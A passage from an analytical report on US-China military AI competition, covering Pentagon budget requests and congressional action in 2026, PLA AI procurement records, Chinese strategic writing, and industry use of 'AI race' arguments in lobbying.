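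The administration talks about speed and adoption, but it wanted to spend most of its proposed budget increase on things other than drones and AI. Drones and AI together come to $112 billion, which is no more than about a quarter of the increase even if all of that were new money. The reconciliation request also had $113 billion for the defence industrial base, $47 billion for munitions, $17.5 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield and $6.7 billion for F-35 fighters, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* (Rainey, 2026) adds a new class of battleships and the need to refill stockpiles after the war with Iran.

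### What Congress had done by December 2026

House appropriators released a bill of about $1 trillion in June (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). Their accompanying report called the administration's reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated" and argued that annual bills should fund equipment the Pentagon buys every year. The House passed a budget resolution, the first step towards reconciliation, but with $60 billion for defence instead of $350 billion. Most of the $60 billion was for munitions and the costs of current conflicts. The Senate had not acted by mid-October, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026).

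By the end of October, defence officials and congressional staff were working on a plan closer to $1.1 trillion, according to a Politico report that Rainey summarises. Senior Senate Republicans had warned that they lacked the votes for a party-line bill. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections a few days later and will control them from January.

In November, Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a bill of nearly $1.1 trillion and moved about $69 billion into it from the reconciliation request. According to the committee's *Defense, 2027*, the bill has $6.2 billion, spread across the armed services, for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG. The $3 billion would be about thirteen times DAWG's fiscal 2026 budget but only a twentieth of what the Pentagon wanted. The senators also proposed $47.2 billion for munitions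 and $42 billion for ships.

President Trump insisted on 2 December that the $1.5 trillion "cannot be cut". Three days later the White House budget director, Russell Vought, conceded that reconciliation could no longer provide it, because that route had depended on Republicans controlling both chambers. He said the White House would look for "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. A stopgap law due to expire on 11 December was then funding the Pentagon. Such laws normally keep programmes at about the previous year's level, so Congress had provided none of the $53.6 billion that the administration had hoped to get through reconciliation.

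Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that if Congress refuses the money, the department would consider giving up some of its more expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for drones. Giving them up would be better evidence for the capacity claim than any request for extra money, because the Pentagon would be choosing new technology over part of its existing arsenal. It would also fit Huntington's account of a race in quality, in which new weapons replace old ones and the total hardly changes.

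The Pentagon has meanwhile delivered some equipment with money it already had. In 2026 it sent US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 unmanned boats and underwater vehicles, and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems. Most of these items were defensive. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports a total cost of $782 million. Deliveries to the Indo-Pacific, where the United States would fight China, are planned for later, so the most visible American deliveries of the year served a different conflict.

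### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. In the US military, services such as the Army and Navy recruit, train and buy equipment, while combatant commands direct forces in operations. The new command would be a combatant command led by a four-star officer, but it would also have "service-like authorities" to buy and deploy unmanned systems for all the services.

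In a memorandum of 30 November, the officials preparing the command scheduled it to start operating on 1 October 2027. They planned to discuss its proposed powers with Congress by the end of December and send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They described part of its mission as "winning the cost exchange", which means using cheap drones against an enemy's expensive weapons.

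A new command of this kind needs a law. If Congress does not pass one, under the memorandum Hegseth would delegate powers he already has. Support in Congress for including the command in the annual defence authorisation bill looks tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Hegseth had tied the plan to about $50 billion of the reconciliation money. In October the Pentagon began folding DAWG into a new task force within Special Operations Command, which is to help prepare for the command, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. In early December the command had a planning team and a timetable, but no commander, no authorising law and no sign of the money Hegseth wanted for it.

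### The totals against Wallace's threshold

Wallace looked for military spending that grows by more than 10% a year after inflation. The American request is for a much larger increase. Rainey puts it nearly 50% above current levels, and Raw Story's *Trump poised to be snubbed his own party* (2026) reports a 42% rise from the previous year. These figures imply a fiscal 2026 total between $1 trillion and $1.06 trillion.

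The plan was for about $1.1 trillion. Defense Daily reported in *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, expected Congress to approve a total closer to $1 trillion.

| Fiscal 2027 total | Growth if fiscal 2026 was $1 trillion | Growth if fiscal 2026 was $1.06 trillion |
|---|---|---|
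| $1.5 trillion (requested) | 50% | 42% |
| $1.1 trillion (officials' plan in October) | 10% | 4% |
| $1 trillion (Coons's forecast) | 0% | −6% |

These rates are before inflation, so neither of the likelier totals would pass the test.

Fiscal 2026 was itself unusual because Republicans used reconciliation to add roughly $150 billion for defence, according to MeriTalk. The fiscal 2026 totals above appear to include this money. Without it, the budget would have been about $850 to $910 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes a fiscal 2026 request in which regular spending rose by less than inflation. If regular spending stayed roughly flat that year, the extra money, which Congress approved, raised the total by about 17%, well above the threshold.

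A final total of $1.1 trillion for fiscal 2027 would mean the budget had grown 10 to 14% a year since fiscal 2025, before adjusting for inflation, and $1 trillion would mean 5 to 8%. The Pentagon can also spread reconciliation money over several years, so its actual spending will rise more smoothly than the sums Congress approves. The United States is therefore near Wallace's threshold and could end up on either side of it. Either way, a single surge that lapses when one party loses Congress is a doubtful case of an arms race, because its timing follows domestic elections so closely.

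The militarisation claim depends on the military's share of national resources. The Senate committee's proposal would be 3.22% of American output, which the committee calls substantially less than the Cold War average. The full $1.5 trillion would be about 4.5% of the same output.

China's official budget has grown much more steadily. The government announced rises of 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and about 7% for 2026, which brings the budget to roughly 1.9 trillion yuan (about $275 billion). Since Chinese inflation has been close to zero, growth after inflation has also been about 7%. That is above the 4 to 5% that Wallace considered normal but below 10%. The budget is also growing faster than the Chinese economy, so the military's share of the economy is rising slowly.

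The official figure leaves out some military spending, and outside estimates are higher. The missing part affects the growth rate only if it is growing at a different pace from the official budget. If China spent twice the official amount, the hidden half would have to be growing by more than 13% a year to bring total growth above Wallace's threshold. The published figures can't rule that out. Trump has said that Chinese military spending exceeds $4 trillion once subsidies are included, which is more than fourteen times the official budget. McFaul and colleagues put estimates of Chinese military spending at several hundred billion dollars a year.

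Whatever Congress decides, the official Chinese figures fail Wallace's test, which both countries have to pass at the same time.

### How much AI the PLA buys

PLA units post some of their purchases online, partly to attract bids from companies outside the traditional arms industry. A purchase can produce a request for proposals, which describes what the unit wants, and an award notice, which lists the winner and often the price. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has used these records in three studies of Chinese military AI.

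In the earliest study, CSET identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 records from 2020 published by PLA units and state-owned defence companies. CSET found that about 1.9% of the public contracts the PLA awarded between April and November of that year involved AI or autonomy. The 343 contracts are 0.5% of the 66,000 records, so the 1.9% must refer to a smaller group. The PLA seemed most interested in AI for analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in autonomous vehicles.

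CSET judged that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and that its investment was roughly equivalent to the US military's. That minimum is 0.9% of China's official 2020 military budget of about $180 billion, close to Scharre's figure of 0.7% for the Pentagon. The American estimate of $5 billion is about three times as large in dollars, but it covers research and development, whereas the Chinese estimate covers systems and equipment. The estimates can therefore support either rough parity or a threefold American lead, and are not strong evidence for either.

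For 2023 and 2024, McFaul and colleagues added up the prices in their award notices. Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 gave a value, and these came to $535.5 million over the two years, or about $270 million a year, which is around 0.1% of the official defence budget. This total does not mean that Chinese spending on AI had collapsed since 2020, because it is a sum of published prices and the earlier figure was an estimate for the whole PLA.

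Public notices may also show mainly the early stages of larger work. McFaul and colleagues explain that a company that does well on an open contract can gain access to others that the PLA awards by invitation or without competition. These later contracts can be more profitable, and they may not appear in the data.

The notices give some idea of growth. McFaul and colleagues lacked a set of contracts for the first four months of 2023, so they compared May to December in each year. The number of AI-related awards rose 20%, from 1,039 to 1,249 (they report 16%), and their value rose 12.5%, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. Both rates are well above the growth of the defence budget, which fits the Chinese government's stated emphasis on intelligentization. But one year of change in a small public sample is weak evidence, and units may have posted more of their contracts.

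These sums don't show which country spends more on military AI. The $54.6 billion that the Pentagon requested for DAWG is about a hundred times the value of the Chinese notices, but the $225.9 million that the group received in fiscal 2026 is slightly less than the notices' yearly average. The American figures also cover one organisation's budget, much of it for hardware, while the Chinese figures cover whatever AI-related purchases PLA units chose to publish.

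### Who wins the contracts

Private companies won the most contracts in the notices from 2023 and 2024, but state-owned companies won most of the money. Among the 338 organisations that McFaul and colleagues examined closely, state-owned firms won $242.9 million, companies that reported no state ownership won $100.8 million, and universities and research institutes won $43.4 million. State-owned firms' contracts averaged about $747,000, more than four times the average for either other group. More than a third of the research institutions' contracts gave no price, so their total is probably the most understated.

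China Electronics Technology Group Corporation won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned company. It makes military radars and drones, and software that lets drones operate in swarms. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, worth a total of $19.8 million. iFlytek Digital was the only private company to win at least 20. Its contracts included a speech translation system and a decision-support tool.

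iFlytek Digital also shows how uncertain the "private" category is. McFaul and colleagues counted a company as private if it did not report state ownership, but acknowledge that many such firms almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. iFlytek Digital used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that has supplied Chinese police surveillance and has links to the Academy of Sciences. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but the new owners included iFlytek executives.

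Private companies won 61% of the contracts for which they were listed as bidders, and state-owned companies won 63%. Each notice lists only the three strongest bids, so these figures overstate the success rates of both groups. The similar rates could mean that competition is open, but they would be misleading if private companies were more often among the unlisted bidders.

The PLA has used commercial AI firms since at least 2020, before the current boom in language models. CSET found in the 2020 records that most of the PLA's AI suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. Of the 273 suppliers it identified, only 8% were on American export-control or sanctions lists.

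### What the PLA asks for

Award notices usually contain little about how a product will be used, so Probasco and colleagues studied requests for proposals instead. They used keywords and a language model to select the AI-related requests from a larger collection, translated them with a model, and then read a large subset themselves. They focused mainly on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting, and left most requests for robots, vehicles and chips to later studies.

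Most of the requests had small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is trying out prototypes and does not expect each one to succeed. They found no request for a major weapons system. The PLA seems to be at an early stage of adoption, still finding out what is useful. Many requests also require a company to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out some of the newest firms. The PLA does not always apply this rule, since units have asked for models from DeepSeek, an AI company founded in 2023.

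Probasco and colleagues were struck by how many requests would help the PLA find American ships and submarines. Some were for algorithms to identify underwater objects from sonar, and others were to make torpedoes better at homing in on a target. The PLA also wanted models of ocean noise, salinity and temperature. Salinity and temperature affect how sound travels underwater, and a submarine is easier to detect once a navy knows the sea's background noise. American submarines are generally quieter than Chinese ones and could play a large part in a war over Taiwan.

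For space operations, PLA units requested algorithms to work out satellites' orbits and orientation, and to let satellites in low orbits observe others in higher ones. They also requested tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications. The US military relies heavily on satellites, so Probasco and colleagues see these projects too as attempts to counter an American advantage.

Their evidence for this focus is weaker than the 9,000 requests might suggest. They did not count requests by task, so the emphasis on ships and satellites is their impression from reading. Many maritime requests would suit a fishing fleet or weather service as well as a navy, and they assumed a military purpose because the PLA was the buyer. Some of the space requests may involve ordinary orbital calculations rather than AI, and the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor detects.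 The documents are no longer online and the paper does not cite them individually, so other researchers cannot easily check its interpretation. However, the CSET study of the 2020 records reported the same interest in undersea surveillance, so the pattern is less likely to be a result of which documents were selected.

Other requests have little to do with the United States, and some are for internal control, so not every purchase should be counted as a move against Washington. One unit wanted more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses for a security system. Another asked for portable equipment to make deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) for use in Tibet. Several requests were for software to monitor people's phone use, perhaps that of the PLA's own staff.

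A few requests were more ambitious, including one for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Such a system would matter a great deal if the PLA used it regularly, but a request is evidence only that someone wanted it.

### American chips in Chinese requests

PLA units also made hundreds of requests between 2023 and 2026 for advanced AI hardware designed in the United States, according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which American rules bar from export to China. It wanted them to model how objects appear to radar-type and infrared sensors. Another request, in July 2025, specified a server with Nvidia H20 chips for simulations. In July 2024, a unit seeking supercomputer time required the supplier to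 offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

The quantities requested are small. Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers, while leading AI companies train models on many thousands of chips. The supercomputer request was for 10 million core hours, about what 1,140 processor cores would provide in a year. The known requests would support research and running existing models, but they are not evidence of a military programme to train the largest ones. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot tell how widely the PLA uses American chips.

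The requests show that some Chinese military units want American chips, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the military could not rely on them because of security concerns. But many other documents require Chinese technology, and a Reuters review in Taipei Times (2025) found that PLA-affiliated organisations were seeking and using chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

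The PLA can also benefit from American chips indirectly, by using models that Chinese companies trained on them. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, an independent review, found dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters could not verify all of the tenders it described. McFaul and Bresnick found similar requests, including one for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles and another for a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions. They conclude that restricting chip sales to Chinese companies would also slow the PLA.

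Their evidence shows that the PLA wants both the chips and the models, but not how much slower it would be without them. That depends on how good Huawei's chips are and how much computing power the military needs. Running an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one.

The chip requests suggest that the PLA is trying to build part of its AI capability on products from the country it expects to fight, a situation with no close parallel in the nuclear competition. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way for Nvidia to export H200 chips to China under licence. If the administration believed that an AI race would decide the next war and that these chips mattered to the PLA, it would have had good reason not to do so.

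### What the budgets and notices leave out

Both countries keep some of their military AI secret. American budget documents describe classified programmes only in outline, if at all, and the CSET studies exclude classified contracts. The secret projects may also differ in kind from the public ones, since a military unit can safely advertise for translation software or security cameras but has good reason to hide a new missile's guidance system. If so, the published records make the PLA's AI look more like office software and small experiments than it is.

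AI inside larger weapons is hard to find in either record. A Pentagon budget line for an aircraft does not normally separate the cost of its AI from that of its engines. The Chinese requests for proposals omit major weapons, so they also omit the software in new warships, aircraft and missiles.

Military spending figures also omit private investment, which is an even larger gap. The defence budget shows what the Pentagon pays to use commercial models, but not the huge sums companies spent developing them. PLA records leave out companies' development costs too. Some Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, are free to download, so a PLA unit with suitable computers could use one without issuing a tender or paying anyone. Military use of AI could therefore grow quickly while recorded military spending on it hardly changed.

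The records also show little about results. An appropriation lets the Pentagon buy drones, and an award notice commits a company to supply a product, but neither proves that anything arrived or worked. Probasco and colleagues have no information on how the systems performed or whether units adopted them. American evidence on delivery is better, since the Pentagon has published the number of drones it sent to Central Command, but that evidence doesn't cover how much AI the drones carry or how well they perform.

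## What strategists, officials and the public say

Budgets and procurement notices show what the two militaries buy but seldom why. If each side is arming because the other is, its planners should name the other when they explain why they want military AI. Chinese military writers often name the United States. The Pentagon's published AI strategy does not mention China, although American officials and companies constantly mention it elsewhere.

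### Chinese writing on military AI

Zeng's *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles, published from 1988 to 2022 and totalling more than 800,000 characters. Zeng found them by searching China's largest academic database for titles containing both "military" and "intelligent" (the Chinese term for AI contains the word for "intelligent"). Zeng reviewed each article and used software to count words and find which words appeared next to "USA". The authors are mainly officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, and most work for military institutes, universities or companies.

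Ninety of the articles, or 64%, mention the United States. The country's name is among the twenty most frequent words and appears more often than the names of all other countries combined. These counts are weak evidence of rivalry, because anyone writing about new weapons is likely to mention the leading military power, and 50 articles on military AI do not mention it. The articles' descriptions of the United States are more revealing than the counts.

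Chinese writers on military AI use the United States as a benchmark, and China usually compares badly. One group described Chinese progress as "relatively lagging behind", and others thought that even Israel and Russia were ahead of China in practical use. Chinese writers also treat the United States as a model, borrowing its policies, operational concepts and even vocabulary, such as drone swarms. American success also makes them anxious. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, wrote in 2017 that the world's military powers, led by the United States, were trying to widen the gap with potential opponents, and concluded that China "urgently needs to catch up".

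Hu Xiaofeng, of the PLA National Defence University, argued in 2016 that catching up would be harder with intelligentization than with earlier military changes. A military behind in mechanization can buy new equipment, and one behind in informatization can catch up gradually. But with intelligentization, Hu wrote, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might come first. Huntington drew the opposite lesson from ironclads and hydrogen bombs, where the challenger usually caught up within a few years. If Hu's view is common in the PLA, it gives Chinese planners a reason to hurry regardless of how much the United States spends.

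Zeng contrasts these articles with American headlines of the time, many of which said that China had won the AI race or soon would. American commentators worried about being overtaken, while the Chinese authors mostly wanted to narrow the gap. Each side apparently overestimated the other's progress.

Few of the 140 articles urge caution. In one that does, published in 2022, Li Hao and Du Yanbo warn that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI would bring the PLA "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

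### From the Third Offset to China's 2017 plan

In the oldest article, from 1988, Qian Xiaojiang already pointed to American progress on AI systems to support military decisions and urged China to "have some sense of urgency". Few Chinese defence writers took up the subject again until 2015.

Zeng links the surge of interest after that to a series of American events. In late 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, introduced the "Third Offset" strategy, under which the Pentagon would use new technology to preserve its military advantage. The first two offsets used nuclear weapons and then precision weapons to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces. Many Chinese strategists saw the Third Offset as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia.

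In early 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. Some foreign analysts called this China's "Sputnik moment". Hu and two colleagues wrote an analysis of AlphaGo that is the most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles. They thought the program's methods could transform military decision-making. An army research fund helped pay for their work.

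Later in 2016 the White House published a national AI research plan and a report on the future of AI, which many Chinese strategists read as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy. In July 2017 China's State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a leading AI power by 2030. Foreign analysts noticed that it closely resembled the American documents in both goals and details. The State Council also wanted to use AI in military command, simulation and equipment, and made military-civil fusion one of the plan's six main tasks.

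Zeng argues that American moves made Chinese strategists insecure and that Beijing responded by copying the American approach. The order of events fits, and the strategists said at the time what had alarmed them. This is better evidence of a reaction than parallel growth in spending, but other explanations are possible. Zeng notes that some Chinese AI programmes began before 2016, so the State Council already had work to build on. Its plan also covers the whole economy, and a government might copy a promising industrial policy from a country it did not fear.

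AlphaGo complicates the sequence further, because it was a civilian program for playing Go, built in London by a company that Google had bought. Chinese defence researchers began looking for its military uses within months. The excitement about it could be a response to technology rather than to the Pentagon, as Buzan's technological explanation would predict. AlphaGo is also close to the case in which Kot's theory expects a government to react to a rival's civilian advance.

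According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Americans have feared losing an AI race to China since Beijing published its 2017 plan. If both accounts are right, Beijing was imitating the United States, and Americans took the plan as a challenge.

### How far the articles reveal policy

Zeng acknowledges that the articles do not represent the PLA's official position. They are all public, so they leave out secret research and internal debate. People who write about military AI also tend to believe in it, which may explain why so few urge caution. The sample stops in 2022, so it offers little evidence of Chinese reactions to the American chip restrictions of that October or to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November.

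The search terms may have skewed the sample too. An article on unmanned submarines or automatic target recognition would be missing unless its title also contained both words. Engineers writing about a particular system may say less about the United States than strategists writing about military AI in general.

The writers' jobs are another reason to read these articles with care. Wang works for one of the PLA's main AI suppliers, so when he writes that China must urgently catch up with the United States, he is also making a case for his industry. Officers and engineers in both countries can use the other's programmes to argue for funding. The articles therefore establish that the United States is the standard comparison in Chinese arguments for military AI, but not that the PLA would want less AI without that comparison.

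The PLA has requested tools to use against American submarines and satellites. A unit that requests a product intends to spend money on it, which suggests that the concern with the United States is more than a way to win budgets.

### The reasons in American documents

In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth used the word "race" five times and named no foreign country. He wrote of "adversaries" and "the enemy", and told officials to approach difficult trade-offs "as if we were at war". But he traced the race to American companies, describing the transformation of warfare as a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation".

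His 30-day limit for putting new models into use makes the Department of War's timetable depend on when OpenAI or Google releases a model, so the timetable would be the same if the PLA stopped work tomorrow. Other targets, such as how fast each project deploys its tools and how many people use them, also make no reference to a rival. This fits the technological explanation much better than the action-reaction one.

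The unclassified memorandum is only part of American policy, however. Hegseth sent a classified annex separately and mentioned further special initiatives in other annexes, any of which may be about China. His readers in the Pentagon would already know who the main adversary is. The Department of War's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, set the goal of becoming the "world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force", which means being ahead of every other military, including China's.

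The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens by describing a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. In the introduction, senior officials Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits, and compared the contest to the space race. They did not name the United States' rivals, and President Trump's message at the front referred only to "our global competitors".

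The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, asks the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. It also says that China has rapidly expanded its power grid while American energy capacity has stagnated, and calls for action against Chinese influence in international standards bodies. The section on the armed forces does not mention China, but calls for military AI to "maintain" America's "global military preeminence". It proposes a virtual testing ground, AI courses at military colleges and priority access to companies' computing power in an emergency.

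The White House told defence and intelligence officials to compare regularly how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries had adopted AI in their national security agencies, and then to adjust American adoption in response. If officials follow this recommendation, a Chinese advance would lead to a documented American decision. The assessments would probably be secret, but budget changes that followed might not be.

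Outside these documents, American officials speak more openly about China. When Trump announced AI measures in January 2025, he said that "China is a competitor and others are competitors", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Mary Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, assumed that the plan was about a race with China. The Biden administration talked more in public about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but Axios reporters quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) recalled that every background conversation with its senior officials "came back to China" and that the officials calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead.

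Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, has since made the argument under his own name. In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), he calls technology the central front in the competition with China.

American policymakers almost certainly have China in mind, but it is less clear that they would slow down without it. A comparison of three AI narratives, summarised by the British International Studies Association, describes the American one as treating AI leadership as a way to keep global leadership and military superiority. A government that wants to stay ahead of everyone will keep arming even when its nearest rival pauses. China may therefore affect how urgently the United States pursues military AI more than whether it does.

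### China's official position

The Chinese government presents itself as an opponent of the race. On 11 March 2026 a defence ministry spokesperson, Jiang Bin, responded to reports that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted military access to American companies' AI. Jiang said China opposed using a lead in AI "to pursue absolute military dominance" or to violate other countries' sovereignty, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits in war*. He said that weapons "must be put under human control", objected to giving algorithms the power to decide who lives or dies, and warned of a future like that in the film *The Terminator*. He also said China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance.

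At the UN in October 2026, another official, Sun Xiaobo, called for stronger arms control and more cooperation on peaceful technology, as China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reported.

Jiang was reacting to an American policy, since the demand for unrestricted access resembles the "any lawful use" terms in Hegseth's strategy, but he did not say that China would buy or build anything because of the Pentagon's demand. Chinese officials blame the United States for militarising AI, but they seldom explain the PLA's own modernisation as a response to American AI. The clearest Chinese statements of action and reaction are in the academic articles, which are not government statements.

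The official position that weapons should stay under human control would also restrict the PLA little. It does not rule out AI for finding submarines, planning operations or recommending targets, and most of the PLA's known requests are for software of this kind. How much it would restrict drones depends on what counts as control. A loose definition would cover not only an officer who approves every strike but also one who launches a swarm and can call it back.

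If Chinese strategists really believe that China is behind, they also have a strategic reason for this position, because limits on the leader would help China. Victor Gao, the think-tank official who accused Washington of militarising AI, also argued that China's open-source models could weaken American dominance, according to ChinaTechNews. China could sincerely want restraint and also benefit from it. Zeng calls Beijing's commitments a progressive move but questions how far its actions will match them.

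### Race talk in American lobbying

Some researchers think the race story comes more from American interests than from anything China has done. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, examined the idea that China is racing the United States to superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) in order to dominate the world. He concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

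He and three co-authors then traced how the technology industry used the story. One of them described their findings in Transformer, with examples from nearly a decade of lobbying. In 2017, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. He said OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch. Other companies and campaigns have since used China to argue for very different policies.

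| Speaker or campaign | Argument | Policy it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | Limits on technology such as facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones | Lighter regulation |
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI | China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI | A bigger Pentagon budget for AI |
| Website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | A California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI" | Rejecting the bill |
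| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | China could overtake the United States if it built powerful AI first | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser controls on chip exports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | American AI must prevail over China's | More data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |

In its 2025 comments on the then-upcoming AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found similar language in other companies' comments. Anthropic cited China's work on powerful AI with military uses, and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition".

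Amodei and Nvidia both want the United States to win, but Amodei would keep chips from China and Nvidia would sell them there. Nvidia makes the chips, while Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers who need them. Administrations have differed in the same way. Biden's officials tried to contain China by restricting chips, whereas David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China had less reason to develop its own. People who believe in a race can therefore favour opposite policies, and their interests and ideology can shape which policy they say the race requires.

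The link to military spending is more direct. Wang told a House subcommittee that the country that brings new technology into its forces fastest wins wars, which is almost exactly the capacity claim. His company, Scale AI, sold AI services to the Pentagon and won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Over roughly the same period, the Pentagon's requests for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or 31% a year. Lobbying may have contributed, but nobody can tell from these figures how much the requests would have grown without it. Wang's claim about Chinese spending is hard to reconcile with CSET's judgement that the two militaries were investing about equally in 2020, unless he was counting something else.

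In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. People with ties to CSET, the research centre that produced the studies of PLA procurement, later helped design the export controls of October 2022. The strong policy views of some CSET alumni do not make its data wrong, but the centre has been involved in this debate. So has Transformer, which discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded CSET while operating as Open Philanthropy.

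He and Heeks reviewed academic and policy writing on an "AI cold war" and concluded that the idea spread largely because officials and commentators treat AI as a matter of national security. Critics of the idea think it exaggerates China's abilities, serves technology firms and defence contractors, and leads to self-reinforcing militarisation. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* likewise draws a parallel between the industry's lobbying and the Biden administration's policy of removing obstacles for AI companies at home while restricting exports to China.

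### A useful argument can still be true

An argument that helps a company may also be correct. Before 1914, arms makers wanted the British to fear the German navy, which was in fact growing. Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China are sincere. The evidence about lobbying concerns who repeats these warnings and why, not what China is doing.

Nvidia also has an interest in telling Washington that the PLA doesn't need American chips, because it wants to sell them in China. Anyone who discounts Wang's warnings because he sells to the Pentagon should discount Nvidia's reassurances too.

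Several analysts with no AI products to sell believe the rivalry is real. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank, attributes the technological competition to incompatible American and Chinese preferences for how the world should be organised. It accuses Beijing of using every instrument of state power to favour Chinese companies. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, and little sign of an arms control agreement.

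Ó hÉigeartaigh's case therefore has to rest on Chinese behaviour, and Transformer's article gives the main evidence. The Chinese government's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed plan for the technology, concentrates on getting AI into ordinary industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. State planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a state-led push for AGI would probably require. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some Chinese firms want AGI. In testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan of Brookings named DeepSeek and Alibaba among them, but he found policymakers and most of the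 industry more interested in other goals.

This is good evidence against a state-led Chinese race to superintelligence, but much weaker evidence about military AI. A government can treat AI as the new electricity in its factories and still want it in torpedoes, as the PLA does. Chinese writers, as well as American ones, have also described military AI as a race. Hu, a Chinese officer, wrote of the fear of never catching up in Chinese, for other Chinese specialists, a year before the 2017 plan caused alarm in Washington.

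"The AI race" can mean a race to build AGI or a military competition, and the two are easily confused. American companies gain from this confusion when they cite the PLA's interest in AI as a reason to relax copyright law or block safety tests. Sceptics make the reverse mistake if they treat Beijing's lack of interest in AGI as proof that there is no military competition.

Talk of a race could also cause one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel it has to once the idea takes hold. Transformer's article contains one small sign of this, a single remark made at a conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was there when the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people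 in China who were arguing for safety rules.

### What the public supports when rivals are arming

If talk of an arms race persuades voters as its users hope, people should support autonomous weapons more when they hear that other countries are building them. Researchers can test this with survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers.

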